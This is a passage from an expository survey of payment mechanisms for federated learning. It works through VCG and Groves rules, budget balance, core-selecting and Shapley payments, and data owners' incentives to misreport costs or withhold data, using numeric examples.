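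*Faithful Edge Federated Learning* (2021) deals with data owners who may send false updates during training. The aim is a model w that minimises the weighted sum of the owners' errors. The VCG rule charges each owner the amount by which its presence raises the others' weighted error, divided by its own weight. To compute this, the server has to repeat the minimisation without that owner, as it does when buying data.

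### Why no honest owner loses

An honest owner i's profit is S − S₋ᵢ. The server can always reject all of i's data, in which case i has no cost, only the others produce revenue, and the best surplus is S₋ᵢ. Since S is the largest surplus over all the server's options, it is at least S₋ᵢ, so the profit is never negative. In the three-owner federation, S is 106.14. The best surplus without A, B or C is 96.64, 101.50 or 86.14 respectively, so their profits are 9.50, 4.64 and 20.

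This argument assumes, as Cong and colleagues state separately, that an owner who contributes nothing has no cost and does not affect the product's value. But a hospital may have to pay lawyers and clean its records before it learns whether the server will accept its data. If the server rejects the data, the VCG payment does not cover these costs.

The guarantee also covers only owners who do not understate their costs. Suppose B's true cost were 1.20 per unit. If it reported this cost honestly, it would sell 7.25 units for 9 and earn 0.30. If it reported 0.98 to win a larger sale, the server would accept all 32 units and pay 36, but the data would cost B 38.40, so it would lose 2.40.

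### Why the payment has to take this form

Honest reporting would still be best for each owner if the server did not subtract S₋ᵢ and instead paid each one the whole revenue minus the others' costs. A would then receive 114.64, B 137.50 and C 122.14, and each would make a profit equal to the full surplus of 106.14. But the server would pay out 374.28 in total for a model that earns 162.

Economists write the whole family of such rules as

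pᵢ = r(x) − Σ cₖ(xₖ) + hᵢ

where hᵢ is a free term that owner i's report cannot influence. This is the Groves form. The VCG payment is the member of the family with hᵢ = −S₋ᵢ. Some authors, among them Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2013), in *Undominated Groves Mechanisms*, also call it the Clarke mechanism.

Green and Laffont (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that no other rule gets both honest reports and the best purchase if participants' valuations can be any continuous function. But data owners' costs might follow a much narrower pattern, such as a constant cost per unit. Owners would then have fewer ways to lie, and other rules might work.

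*Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (Holmström, 1979) ruled this out for most purposes. It showed that only Groves rules work when the set of possible valuations is "smoothly connected", which roughly means that one can gradually turn any valuation in the set into any other without leaving the set. Every convex set, meaning one that contains all weighted averages of its members, is smoothly connected. Fixed unit costs within a range form a convex set, since any weighted average of unit costs of 0.5 and 1.2 is a unit cost between them.

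Truthfulness leaves little freedom in setting B's payments. The server accepts 17.94 units if B states a cost of 1.10 and 7.25 units if B states 1.20, a difference of 10.69 units. If B's true cost is 1.10, it must not gain by stating 1.20, so the server must pay at least 10.69 × 1.10 = 11.76 more for the larger quantity. The server can pay at most 10.69 × 1.20 = 12.83 more, because otherwise B would gain by stating 1.10 when its true cost is 1.20. The VCG payments differ by 12.27, which is within these limits.

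As the two costs move closer together, the limits converge to a single value. When B's stated cost passes a level c, its payment must change by c for each unit B gains or loses. The server buys from B until marginal revenue equals c, so revenue also changes by c per unit. The payment therefore equals revenue plus a constant, and the designer can choose only that constant. If the amounts bought from other owners also change, the payment equals revenue minus those owners' costs, plus a constant, which is the Groves form.

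The example also shows why the set of possible costs must not have gaps. If everyone knew that B's cost was either 1.10 or 1.20, any difference in payment from 11.76 to 12.83 between the two reports would keep B honest. Holmström notes that such exceptions are easy to find when the possible values are separate. He also constructed one without gaps, in which a participant's valuation has a kink at the decision that the efficient rule selects. The payment can then increase with that participant's own report without giving it a reason to lie. Carbajal (2010), in *On the uniqueness of Groves mechanisms and the payoff equivalence principle*, later found a weaker condition that is necessary and sufficient and allows some valuations that are not smooth.

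The weaker Bayesian form of truthfulness gives a designer more freedom to set payments in individual cases. But Holmström reports that, if participants' private information is independent, the payments of any efficient rule that is truthful in this sense must still equal those of a Groves rule in expectation.

Holmström regarded his result as bad news because payments under a Groves rule need not balance. For a federation, the result means that if the server insists on both the best purchase and dominant-strategy truthfulness, it can change the total bill or the price per unit only through hᵢ.

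### What the free term may depend on

The term hᵢ may be constant or depend on the other owners' reports or public information, but it must not depend on i's own stated cost. Suppose the server added a bonus of ten times the unit cost an owner states. B would get a bonus of 9.80 by honestly stating 0.98, but it could state 1.00, still sell all 32 units for 36, and get a bonus of 10.

Like Fair-VCG, Procurement-VCG adds an adjustment to the VCG payment. A negative adjustment works as an entry fee. Cong and colleagues show that honest owners never lose money if and only if the fee for each owner i is at most S − S₋ᵢ, the profit i would otherwise make. But the server cannot base the fee on that profit, because the profit depends on i's own report. It has to set the fee as if i were the least useful owner possible, with the smallest quantity and the highest cost.

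If the server is sure that C holds at least 10 units at a unit cost of at most 1.00, it can charge C a fee. Ten units from such an owner would raise revenue from 126 to 138.26 and cost 10, so C would earn 2.26 even in this worst case. The server can therefore charge a fee of up to 2.26 and pay C as little as 33.74 instead of 36. If C might hold no useful data, the fee has to be zero. Brown University's lecture notes *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism* derive the VCG payment in the same way. It is the Groves rule that protects every honest participant from a loss without paying anyone merely for taking part.

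The adjustment can be arbitrarily large without undermining truthfulness, but the server's revenue limits it. In the Fair-VCG simulation with ten owners, each owner receives an adjustment of about 0.34, including the four whose data the server rejects. Cong and colleagues describe the payment to these four as a small award for participation. The adjustment gives nobody a reason to misstate a cost, but it could attract owners who know that the server will never want their data.

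Fair-VCG also adds a term that appears to break the rule, because it grows with the quality the owner reports. This term is compatible with truthfulness only under the assumption that no owner can overstate quality. An owner who understated quality would lose part of the term, which strengthens the incentive to report honestly. If owners could overstate quality, the term would pay them more for doing so.

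## Budget, computation and repeated rounds

In the three-owner federation, the VCG payments total 90 and the model earns 162, so the server can afford the payments. In general, whether a server can afford them depends on how the value of each owner's data changes with the data the others contribute.

### Why diminishing returns protect the budget

If the server adds A, B and C to the federation one at a time, the three increases in revenue sum to 162. VCG, however, pays each owner as if they had joined last, when new data improves the model least.

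| Owner | Revenue added when joining in the order A, B, C | VCG payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 74.22 | 18 |
| B | 51.78 | 36 |
| C | 36.00 | 36 |
| Total | 162 | 90 |

Cong and colleagues prove that Procurement-VCG payments never exceed revenue if this pattern holds generally, meaning that an owner's data never add more revenue when the others contribute more. Their proof has three steps:

1. Whatever the order in which owners join, the revenue they add sums to total revenue, since a model without data earns nothing.
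2. Under the condition, an owner adds no more in last place than in any earlier place.
3. The VCG payment is at most what the owner adds in last place. If the owner left, the server could keep buying the same amounts from everyone else. It would change them only to raise the surplus, and any such improvement lowers the owner's payment.

Concavity of the revenue function, the condition Cong and colleagues give, is not enough to keep payments within revenue. Suppose revenue is 10 times the square root of the product of two owners' data quantities, which is concave. With 4 and 9 units, the model earns 60, but it earns nothing if either owner is missing. If costs are negligible, each owner therefore receives 60, and the server pays out twice what it earns.

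### When owners are useful only together

A bank holds repayment records and a retailer holds the purchase histories of the same customers. A model trained on both datasets earns the server 100, but a model trained on either one alone earns nothing. Each firm has a cost of 20, so the surplus is 60. Without either firm the surplus would be zero, so under VCG the server pays each firm its cost plus the entire surplus, or 80. The server pays 160 in total and loses 60.

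The server can reduce this loss with an entry fee if it knows the highest cost a firm could have. If no cost can exceed 30, it can charge each firm 50, the profit that a firm with a cost of 30 would make. Each firm then receives 30 and the server keeps 40. If costs can be as high as 60, the largest fee that every firm would accept is 20, so each firm receives 60 and the server loses 20. No other truthful rule that always buys the best data avoids this loss, because all such rules are Groves rules.

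The server would then need a subsidy or have to give up some worthwhile purchases. For example, it could offer each firm a take-it-or-leave-it price of 50, which balances the budget and gives nobody a reason to lie. But if one firm's cost is 60 and the other's is 20, the first refuses and the deal fails, although the model would have earned 20 more than it cost.

Deficits also arise when a model is worthless below a minimum amount of data. Suppose ten hospitals hold one unit each at a cost of 2, and the model earns 100 only if it has all ten units. Each hospital then receives 100 minus the other nine hospitals' combined cost of 18, or 82, so the server pays 820 in total. If an eleventh hospital with the same cost offers its data, the server can replace any of the ten, and each payment falls to 2.

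Researchers often assume that no data owner is indispensable. *Incentivized Truthful Communication for Federated Bandits* (2024), which deals with clients who share what they learn from repeated trial and error, explains that an indispensable client could demand an unlimited payment.

### Owners who also use the model

All these calculations assume the server collects the model's full value. If A, B and C's model is worth 162 to its customers but the server collects only half, the server's income of 81 does not cover the payments of 90.

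A data owner who also uses the model can gain by understating its cost. Suppose B's true cost is 1.20 per unit, and B uses the model for free and gains a tenth of its revenue from doing so. If B reports honestly, the server accepts 7.25 units, and B earns 0.30 as a supplier and 13.50 as a user. If B reports 1.10, the server accepts 17.94 units. B then loses 0.26 as a supplier, but the better model is worth 14.73 to it, so it gains about 0.67 overall by lying.

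Charging B the full value it gets from the model would remove this temptation, since B would no longer gain from a better model. But B has an incentive to understate that value. Procurement-VCG handles this with Crémer and McLean's pricing method, which makes each customer's charge depend on what the other customers report.

Two banks illustrate the method. The model is worth either 20 or 40 to each bank, and the chance that both banks have the same value is 80%. The server sets these charges:

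| A bank's statement | Charge if the other bank states 20 | Charge if the other bank states 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 60 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |

The server charges a bank that states a value of 20 either 10, if the other bank also states 20, or 60, if the other bank states 40. When a bank's value is 20, the other bank states 20 with probability 0.8, so the average charge is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20. When a bank's value is 40, the other bank states 40 with probability 0.8, so pretending to have a value of 20 leads to an average charge of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 60 = 50. The bank does better to tell the truth and pay 40. On average, the server collects from each bank exactly what the model is worth to that bank.

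The device needs strong assumptions. Cong and colleagues require the beliefs about customers' values to be "identifiable and correlated", and the server must know these beliefs to set the charges. If the chance of equal values were really 60%, an honest bank with a value of 20 would pay 30 on average and would rather stay out.

Weaker correlation also requires more extreme charges. At 55%, the server would have to pay a bank 70 in one case and charge it 130 in the other, and at 50% no charges would work. Even when the beliefs are right, an honest bank with a value of 20 pays 60 one time in five. Two banks that each have a value of 40 could also agree to report 20 and pay only 10 each.

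Under Procurement-VCG, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for owners who only supply data. Under Crémer and McLean's charges, the model's users do best by being honest only if the other users are honest too, and they avoid losses only on average. The simulation by Cong and colleagues did not test these charges, because it had no users and generated revenue from a formula.

### Estimating what happens without each owner

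With n owners, the server has to solve n + 1 optimisation problems, one with every owner included and one for each owner left out. This is easy when it has a formula for revenue. When it has to learn revenue and costs from experience, it could need a new series of trials for each owner left out.

Cong and colleagues reduce the work with a loop that they call Report-Interpolation-Maximization. The server starts by buying a quarter of what each supplier offers and then repeats three steps:

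1. **Report.** Each supplier states its marginal cost, meaning the cost of supplying slightly more, at the current purchase and at several smaller ones. The server measures how revenue responds at the same points.
2. **Interpolate.** The server fits a smooth marginal cost curve for each supplier and a revenue curve based on the weights for each owner's data.
3. **Maximise.** The server buys a little more from suppliers whose data add more than they cost, and a little less from the others. It also calculates the best purchase according to the fitted curves and moves a tenth of the way towards it.

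The loop ends when the actual purchase stops changing and matches the best purchase on the fitted curves. The server then calculates the payments by removing each supplier in turn from the fitted curves, without asking anyone further questions. With ten suppliers, doing this without the curves would require ten more series of trials, and each supplier would have to answer questions in nine of them.

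The proof of truthfulness holds only if the fitted curves lead to the same purchase as the real ones, match them at that purchase, and never put costs above their true level elsewhere. Cong and colleagues defend the last condition by noting that noisy data usually make a fitted slope too shallow, which makes the condition likely but not certain. In their simulation, the payments closely followed the exact solution. But the simulated suppliers answered honestly apart from random noise, so the test does not show that owners would be honest.

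*Faithful Edge Federated Learning* uses a different shortcut, for owners who want a model that suits their own data. An owner with unusual data might multiply its updates by a constant to pull the model toward its own data. In an example with two owners holding 50 and 400 data points, the owner with less data would exaggerate only slightly if the two datasets were similar, but without limit if they were very different. The VCG payment charges each owner for the harm it does to the others' results.

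The server first trains the model in the usual way. For each owner, it then continues from the trained model for a few more steps with only the other owners. These steps move the model towards what the others would have chosen on their own, and the server charges the owner the total improvement in the others' results along the way. The server never has to retrain from the beginning.

This shortcut takes less computation per owner as the federation grows. With equal weights, the distance between the best models with and without a given owner shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of owners, so the total time for the payment phase stays within a fixed limit however many owners join. In a large enough federation, the server can skip the extra steps because every charge is close to zero.

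If the server adds random noise to protect privacy, it can no longer rely on short corrections, so it instead divides the owners into clusters and runs one calculation per cluster, leaving that cluster out. The number of clusters needed for a given accuracy grows only with the square root of the number of owners. The comparison used to set an owner's charge excludes its whole cluster, so the owner still cannot influence it.

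The researchers tested both versions with ten simulated owners and images of handwritten digits. Both produced better models than ordinary federated learning in which one owner exaggerated its updates. They also beat separate training, but only when the owners held similar data. Each owner was assigned one digit, and when about 15% or more of the images went to the owner assigned their digit rather than to a random owner, the owners did better by training alone. Payment errors were fairly small with four or more clusters. The tests assumed that owners obeyed the rules once the payments were in place, so they measured the damage from cheating but not whether the payments would prevent it.

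The guarantees are also weaker than those of exact VCG. With high probability, an owner can gain only a little by departing from the protocol if the others follow it. Total charges are never negative, so the server needs no subsidy. But the model ignores the cost of computing and communication, and the payments do not reward anyone for supplying data.

### Core-selecting payments

In *Efficient Core-selecting Incentive Mechanism for Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2023) look for payments that also discourage groups of data owners from leaving. A division of the total gain is in the core if no group of owners could do better by leaving with the server and training a model without the other owners.

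In the example of the bank and the retailer, the VCG payments are outside the core because they leave the server with a loss. A core-selecting rule picks the division in the core closest to the VCG profits. Here it gives each firm half of the surplus, so each receives 50 and the server breaks even.

When the budget is balanced, an owner can gain by lying. If the bank states a cost of 30 instead of 20, the server calculates a surplus of 50 and pays the bank 30 + 25 = 55. If the bank states 80, the surplus disappears and the bank receives 80, which is 30 more than it would receive by reporting honestly. Ji and colleagues prove that an owner cannot gain more by lying than the difference between its VCG payment and its core payment, plus a small tolerance. Choosing core payments close to the VCG payments therefore limits the reward for lying. The tolerance is necessary because poor data can make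 the full model worse than a model trained by a smaller group, in which case there may be no division that satisfies every group.

Like exact Shapley values, exact core payments require a model for every possible group of owners. Ji and colleagues instead sample groups at random. The number of samples they need grows roughly in proportion to the number of owners, and the payments satisfy most groups with high probability. The running time of a single training round grew linearly with the number of owners under sampling and exponentially under the exact method, though the researchers estimated the times for more than ten owners rather than measuring them.

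In another experiment, five simulated owners trained digit-recognition models for ten rounds, and one of them added noise to its images, left out data or used wrong labels. That owner's gain generally fell as the cheating increased, and wrong labels reduced it the most. But when the owner added noise to 10% of its data, its gain rose slightly, because a little noise can stop a model from overfitting. The proof of truthfulness for the VCG-style payments assumes that false data make the model worse, and in this case they did not.

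### When an approximate purchase makes lying pay

Errors in the calculation without owner i do not affect i's incentive to report truthfully, as long as i's report cannot influence them. They change only the part of i's payment that does not depend on i's report, although they can cause losses for the owner or the server. Errors in choosing the actual purchase are more dangerous.

Suppose a model earns 100 once it has 10 units of data. Pine Clinic offers 10 units for 30, and Quay Clinic offers 6 units for 12. Each offer is all or nothing. The best choice is to buy only from Pine, which leaves a surplus of 70. But the server uses a quick rule that buys from the clinic with the lowest cost per unit first and continues until it has enough. Quay costs 2 per unit and Pine costs 3, so the server buys from both.

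Quay's VCG payment is the revenue minus Pine's cost when Quay takes part, minus the same difference when it does not. Both differences are 70, so Quay receives nothing and loses its cost of 12. If Quay falsely states a cost of 20, or 3.33 per unit, the server buys from Pine first and stops. Quay then avoids the loss, and the server makes the better purchase.

*Incentivized Truthful Communication for Federated Bandits* describes a common repair that uses a monotone rule, under which an accepted seller would still be accepted if it had stated a lower cost. The server pays each accepted seller the highest cost that seller could have stated and still been accepted. For Quay this is 18, so it makes a profit of 6 and has no reason to lie. But the server still buys six units it does not need. Pine also remains essential, so this method sets no limit on its payment.

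The proof that the vehicle auction by Tan and colleagues is truthful also works only if the server selects the best possible set of owners after an honest bid, because the proof compares that set with the one the server selects after a false bid.

### Paying exactly what a contribution costs

Procaccia and colleagues treat costs as public and each owner's kind of data as private. Their server looks for the cheapest contributions that keep every owner's error on its own kind of data below a target with a given probability. They give up the VCG payment because the exact optimum is too hard to find.

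Coordination can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose Alice usually draws one kind of example and Bob another, and each has a 2% chance of drawing the other's kind. If each contributes one example, they cover both kinds about 96% of the time. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs 50 draws on average to find an example of the kind Bob usually draws.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that just checking whether a given number of samples is enough can be NP-hard, even with one owner. This means no known method handles every large case in reasonable time. Each training example rules out some wrong models, and finding a small set of examples that rules out all of them is as hard as the classic set cover problem.

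The mechanism therefore uses an approximation. For every pair of candidate models, each owner reports how often the two disagree on its data. The chance that no training example reveals a disagreement is a product with one factor per example. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the server can find the contributions with a linear program, a standard and fast type of optimisation.

With a finite number H of candidate models and an allowed failure probability δ, the total cost is at most (1 + log H / log(1/δ)) times the minimum. In a test on handwriting, the method requested 1.67 times as many samples as necessary with 5 candidate models, and about 4.2 times as many with 50.

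Under the pay-what-you-contribute rule, each owner receives its cost per sample times the number of samples it supplies, plus a constant. An honest owner recovers its costs and reaches its accuracy target, which is worth 1 to it. A false report cannot improve on this, because the payment covers the owner's costs either way and misreporting might make it miss its target.

For two owners, Procaccia and colleagues prove that no other truthful rule exists among those in which an owner's report affects its payment only through the contributions that the server calculates. The proof also requires some slack in the approximation. For example, two reports might lead the server to ask for 400 or 401 samples, although either number would satisfy everyone. If the server paid more for the extra sample than it cost the owner, an owner whose honest report leads to 400 would give the report that leads to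 401. If the server paid less, an owner whose honest report leads to 401 would give the one that leads to 400. The payment must therefore rise by exactly the cost of the sample.

This result does not solve the problem that Fair-VCG addresses, where costs are private and reimbursement would give owners an incentive to overstate them. It also requires that the server can make owners supply the agreed number of samples, and that every owner can reach its target alone for less than the target is worth.

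The rule also needs a source of money. The server can make the constants negative, so that owners or later users of the model pay part of the bill, but owners would leave if the fee exceeded the cost of training on their own. Procaccia and colleagues conclude that a federation needs some outside budget or cost sharing to have both dominant-strategy truthfulness and near-minimal costs.

### Auctions over many rounds

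Many servers select and pay owners in every training round, but running a truthful auction each time does not make the whole series truthful. In the system designed by Tan and colleagues, each round in which an owner takes part lowers its quality score by 5%. Suppose an owner can win today with a profit of 1. Its score tomorrow will be 100 if it stays out today and 95 if it takes part, and its only rival, whose costs are the same, has a score of 92. If scores are measured in money, the owner will make a profit of 8 tomorrow if it stays out today and 3 if it takes part. It therefore earns more over the two days by overstating its cost today and waiting, which brings in 8 instead of 4. The proof by Tan and colleagues compares gains within one round, so it does not cover this strategy.

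Wu's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Cooperation & Competition*, proposes a long-term online VCG auction for this problem. In each round, owners submit bids and the server decides how many training passes each should run (zero means rejection). The owners train, and the server combines their models and pays them. The rounds are connected because the price of an owner's data follows demand. If an owner has averaged four passes and now runs five, it raises the value it places on its data by a quarter, so heavy use in one round makes the next more expensive.

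The auction aims to maximise the surplus over the whole training run, measured as the value of the gain in accuracy minus the owners' costs. Wu redefines the usual guarantees to match:

- Long-term truthfulness means that an owner's total gain over all rounds is highest if it bids honestly.
- Long-term individual rationality means that its total gain is not negative. An owner can still lose money in some rounds, so one that has to leave early may end up with a loss.

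The server cannot specify in advance how the model's accuracy will develop, so Wu uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from repeated trials which allocation works best. VCG payments also require an allocation with each owner left out in turn, so the system has to train a separate program for each case. Copying what one program has learned to the others halves the training time.

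In tests on three standard image datasets, the long-term auction produced 36% more long-term surplus than existing methods, with 37% lower payments. In a preliminary ten-round test, it did worse than a round-by-round auction in rounds 5 and 6 but better in total.

However, a learned allocation is approximate, so it can create the same incentive to lie as the quick rule did for Quay Clinic. Wu models each bid as the owner's estimated true value plus random noise, which does not represent deliberate attempts to exploit the rule.

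### Use in practice

*Incentivized Truthful Communication for Federated Bandits* describes VCG as rarely used in practice because finding the optimum takes too much computation. The optimum is easier to find in Facebook's advertising auctions. In an example from Cong and colleagues, three advertisers compete for three positions on a page. The best allocation gives the best position to the highest bidder, and the advertisers pay 13, 3 and 0. These payments go to the platform, so it never has to fund a deficit.

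A federation has to pay participants for their data, but its revenue depends on a model it has not yet trained. Cong, Ji, Wu and colleagues tested their payment rules on simulated data owners, so their results do not show how companies or hospitals would behave with real money at stake.

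## Why VCG payments differ per unit of quality

In the three-owner federation, the server pays A 18 for 17 units of data quality, and pays B and C 36 each for 32 units each. A therefore receives about 1.06 per unit while B and C receive 1.125, although all three supply the same kind of data. The gap is small here, but it favours larger owners and grows with the difference in size between owners.

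### Arguments for and against a single price

Shi and colleagues define contribution fairness as pay in proportion to contribution. If one number measures contribution, this definition gives every owner the same price per unit. An owner can check that price by dividing its payment by its units. To check a VCG payment, A would need the other owners' stated costs and would have to solve the server's purchasing problem twice. Some data buyers already use simple prices, and Procaccia and colleagues mention platforms that post a fixed price per labelled example and annotation contracts that set a rate per label in advance.

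A single price also removes the reward for size that Vickrey objected to. Suppose A and B merge without collecting any new data. Without the merged firm, the server would have only C's 32 units and revenue of 101.82, so the VCG payment to the firm is 162 − 101.82 = 60.18. As separate firms, A and B received a total of 54. The merged firm receives the extra 6.18 only because the server would now lose both datasets at once.

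According to *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014), the advantages of charging every winner the same price include fairness and a rule that bidders find easy to understand.

One objection to a single price is that owners with different costs earn different profits for identical data. At 1.125 per unit, C earns a profit of 0.625 on each unit and B earns 0.145. A price high enough to bring in B must also be paid to A and C, whose costs are about half of B's. But the server could pay C less only by relying on C's stated cost, which C would then overstate. VCG payments also give larger profits to owners with lower costs.

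In the example of the three clinics, a single price per scan would pay the same for West's rare scans of children as for North's and East's duplicate scans of adults. Weighted units can correct this, but then the dispute is over the weights instead of the price. The weights can also become wrong once another clinic with scans of children joins.

### How the unit price depends on an owner's share

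With square-root revenue, a short formula gives the VCG unit price. Suppose revenue is α√Q, the owner supplies q of the Q units, and the server accepts everything the others offer whether or not this owner takes part. The others' costs then cancel out, and the payment is the revenue that would disappear with the owner:

p = α√Q − α√(Q − q)

Let s = q/Q be the owner's share of the total. Dividing the payment by q gives

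p/q = (α/√Q) × (1 − √(1 − s))/s

Since s equals (1 − √(1 − s)) × (1 + √(1 − s)), the fraction simplifies to 1/(1 + √(1 − s)). The marginal price, which is what one more unit would add to revenue, is α/(2√Q). The owner's unit price is therefore

**2/(1 + √(1 − s)) times the marginal price.**

In the three-owner federation, the marginal price is 9/√81 = 1. A's share s is 17/81, so √(1 − s) is 8/9 and A's unit price is 18/17, or about 1.059. For B and C, √(1 − s) is 7/9 and each one's unit price is 18/16, or 1.125.

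The price per unit rises with an owner's share because the rule pays for all of the owner's units as one block. Without B, the federation would have 49 units, and one more would add 1.29. With all of B's units, one more would add only 1.00. B's price per unit is the average added value over this range. A has fewer units, so A's average covers only the range from 1.125 down to 1.00.

The table shows how far the VCG unit price lies above the marginal price. The last column repeats the calculation for a revenue curve that flattens faster, the fourth root of Q.

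| Owner's share of the data | Square-root revenue | Fourth-root revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| 25% | 7.2% | 11% |
| 50% | 17% | 27% |
| 100% | 100% | 300% |

If revenue rose linearly, every owner would receive the same price, with no premium. The premium also shrinks when the other owners have data to spare. In a simulation of Fair-VCG by Cong and colleagues, ten owners held between 0.5 and 5 units each. When every unit cost 0.20, the server bought everything, and the VCG part of the payment was about 0.30 per unit for the smallest owner and 0.32 for the largest, as the formula predicts. When every unit cost 0.40, the server left some data unbought. It could have replaced any owner's data with equally good data at 0.40, so the VCG part was exactly 0.40 per unit for each owner it bought from, which left them no profit on that part.

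### Shapley shares favour small owners

In the three-owner federation, paying each owner its Shapley value reverses the ranking of unit prices.

| Owner | Units | VCG payment | VCG per unit | Shapley share of revenue | Shapley per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 18 | 1.059 | 38.80 | 2.28 |
| B | 32 | 36 | 1.125 | 61.60 | 1.93 |
| C | 32 | 36 | 1.125 | 61.60 | 1.93 |
| Total | 81 | 90 | | 162 | |

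The difference comes mainly from the orders in which an owner joins first. The first units of data are by far the most valuable, and a small owner who joins first supplies only those units. When joining first, A adds 4.37 per unit and B adds 3.18. VCG payments depend only on what an owner adds when joining last, and in that case A adds slightly less per unit than B.

Owners can therefore gain by merging under VCG and by splitting under Shapley. If C enrols as two owners with 16 units each, its combined Shapley share rises from 61.60 to 68.26, while its combined VCG payment falls from 36 to 33.76. A and B gain 6.18 by merging under VCG but would lose about 7.31 under Shapley.

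Jain's fairness index, which comes from research on computer networks, can measure how unequal the prices are. Shi and colleagues suggest using it more widely in federated learning. The index is the square of the sum of the unit prices, divided by the number of owners times the sum of the squared prices. It equals 1 when all prices are equal. It is 0.999 for the VCG prices above and 0.993 for the Shapley prices, so two owners' prices can differ by nearly a fifth even when the index is very close to 1.

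Shapley shares also add up to the full 162, which leaves the server nothing to run the training, whereas VCG leaves it 72. *FedMark-FM* (2026), which proposes a data market for adapting large pre-trained models, argues that Shapley rewards are popular because of their fairness axioms. According to the paper, VCG-style rules have stronger truthfulness results, but these hold only under restrictive assumptions about what the server can observe.

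### Why an exactly equal price rewards withholding

The simplest way to equalise the prices would be to divide the total VCG payment by the number of units, so that the server pays 90/81, or 1.111, for each one. The total payment would stay the same, but honest reporting would no longer be B's best choice.

B can offer only 25 of its 32 units, so the federation has 74 units and earns 154.84. The VCG payments would be 18.94 for A, 28.84 for B and 38.19 for C, a total of 85.98, so the average price per unit rises to 1.162.

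| Units B offers | Average price | B's profit at the average price | B's profit under VCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.111 | 4.20 | 4.64 |
| 25 | 1.162 | 4.55 | 4.34 |

At the average price, withholding 7 units costs B the profit on them, which is 7 × 0.131 = 0.92. But it raises the price of B's other 25 units by about 0.051 each, a gain of 1.27, so B ends up 0.35 ahead. B could do slightly better by offering 23 units. Under VCG, withholding the 7 units costs B 0.30.

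An owner's incentive to withhold data depends on the size of its share and on how close its cost is to the price. C has as much data as B, but it would give up 0.61 on each unit it withheld, so it would lose more by withholding 7 units than it would gain from the higher price. A and C both profit when B withholds, with A's payment rising from 18.89 to 19.75.

Changing the total bill would not solve the problem. Any rule that guarantees both honest reports and the best purchase must have the Groves form: revenue minus the others' costs, plus a free term. Suppose two owners hold a and b units, and costs are so low that the server always buys everything. Owner 1 then receives r(a + b) + h₁(b), and owner 2 receives r(a + b) + h₂(a), with the other owner's cost folded into the free terms h₁ and h₂. Equal unit prices require

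[r(a + b) + h₁(b)]/a = [r(a + b) + h₂(a)]/b

which rearranges to

(a − b) × r(a + b) = b × h₁(b) − a × h₂(a)

One term on the right depends only on b and the other only on a, so raising a from 8 to 15 must change the right side by the same amount whatever b is. With revenue of 18√Q, the left side rises by 630 when b is 1 but by about 603 when b is 10, so no choice of free terms can satisfy both cases. With straight-line revenue, the equation has a solution, which pays every owner the same fixed amount per unit.

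Fair-VCG's extra term for an owner's own quality loosens this restriction, but it only narrows the gaps without closing them.

Economists know B's trick from auctions, where Ausubel and colleagues call it demand reduction by buyers and supply reduction by sellers. In one of their examples, two bidders compete for two identical items. Each bidder values the two items equally, at an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. The two highest bids win, and each item sells at the highest losing bid.

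A bidder who wants both items must make two bids, and the lower bid may set the price the bidder pays for the item it would win anyway. In one equilibrium, each bidder therefore bids its true value for one item and zero for the other, so each wins one item and pays nothing. The items are then worth a total of 100 to the winners on average, compared with 133 if both went to the bidder who values them more. With honest bidding, Vickrey's multi-unit auction achieves the average total value of 133 and brings the seller 67 on average.

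The single-price auction also has an honest equilibrium in this example, but that equilibrium is fragile. Ausubel and colleagues prove that, when bidders have constant values up to a capacity limit, an equilibrium can be efficient only if the bidders are similar and have equal capacities that divide the supply exactly. In most other cases, some bidder can influence the price of items it will win, and it gains by holding back.

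Real markets show the same behaviour. In a German auction of mobile-phone spectrum in October 1999, the two main bidders split ten blocks equally after two rounds. One bidder proposed the split in the first round, and the other accepted it in the second. In California's wholesale electricity market, where a single price applied to all sellers, summer spending rose from $2 billion in 1999 to $9 billion in 2000. Ausubel and colleagues cite research that attributed more than half of the increase to market power.

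They do not conclude that a single price is a bad rule. When a large bidder holds back, smaller rivals benefit, as A did when B withheld data. A single price also spares small bidders from guessing the clearing price. When the US Treasury tested a single price for its securities, the five largest buyers' share fell by 10 percentage points in the auctions that changed. In a federation that wants to attract small clinics, these benefits may be worth some loss of surplus. When B withholds 7 units, the surplus falls from 106.14 to 105.84, a loss of less than a third of a percent.

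Competition also weakens the incentive to hold back. *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014) reports that adding bidders or units can significantly reduce this problem under a single price. Ausubel and colleagues describe sports card auctions in which bidders held back less as competition grew, but never stopped doing so entirely.

### Ten suppliers with nearly equal prices

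The same logic makes VCG prices nearly equal in a federation of many small owners. Cong and colleagues simulated Procurement-VCG with ten suppliers whose capacities ran from 1 to 10 units. Revenue was 500 times the square root of the total quantity. Costs grew with the square of the quantity, with coefficients that also ran from 1 to 10, and the supplier with the most capacity had the highest cost coefficient.

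The payments varied widely, but the prices per unit of quality were close. Cong and colleagues call this "equal pay for equal work" and attribute it to the number of suppliers, arguing that each supplier's influence tends towards an average as the federation grows.

Solving the model exactly with the published settings gives unit prices between about 46.3 and 47.6, compared with a marginal price of 46.05. The server buys about 29.5 units, and no supplier provides more than 16% of them. The share formula gives the largest supplier a premium of 4.2% over the marginal price, but the actual premium is 3.3% because the more expensive suppliers have spare capacity and would sell more if the largest supplier left.

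The number of suppliers matters only because having more of them usually makes each one's share smaller. For example, a federation might have one national hospital chain with half the data and nine local clinics that split the rest equally. If the server would buy all the available data with or without any one of them, the chain would still receive 17% more than the marginal price, while each clinic would receive only 1.4% more.

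Suppliers received nearly equal prices but made unequal profits. The cheapest supplier sold its one unit at a cost of 1 and made a profit of about 45. The most expensive supplier sold 2.3 units at an average cost of 23 and made a profit of about 24 per unit. If fair pay means equal profits, the simulated payments were far from fair. Every supplier in the simulation had identical data, so the results do not show whether prices stay close when some data are rare.

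### Shapley against an externality mechanism

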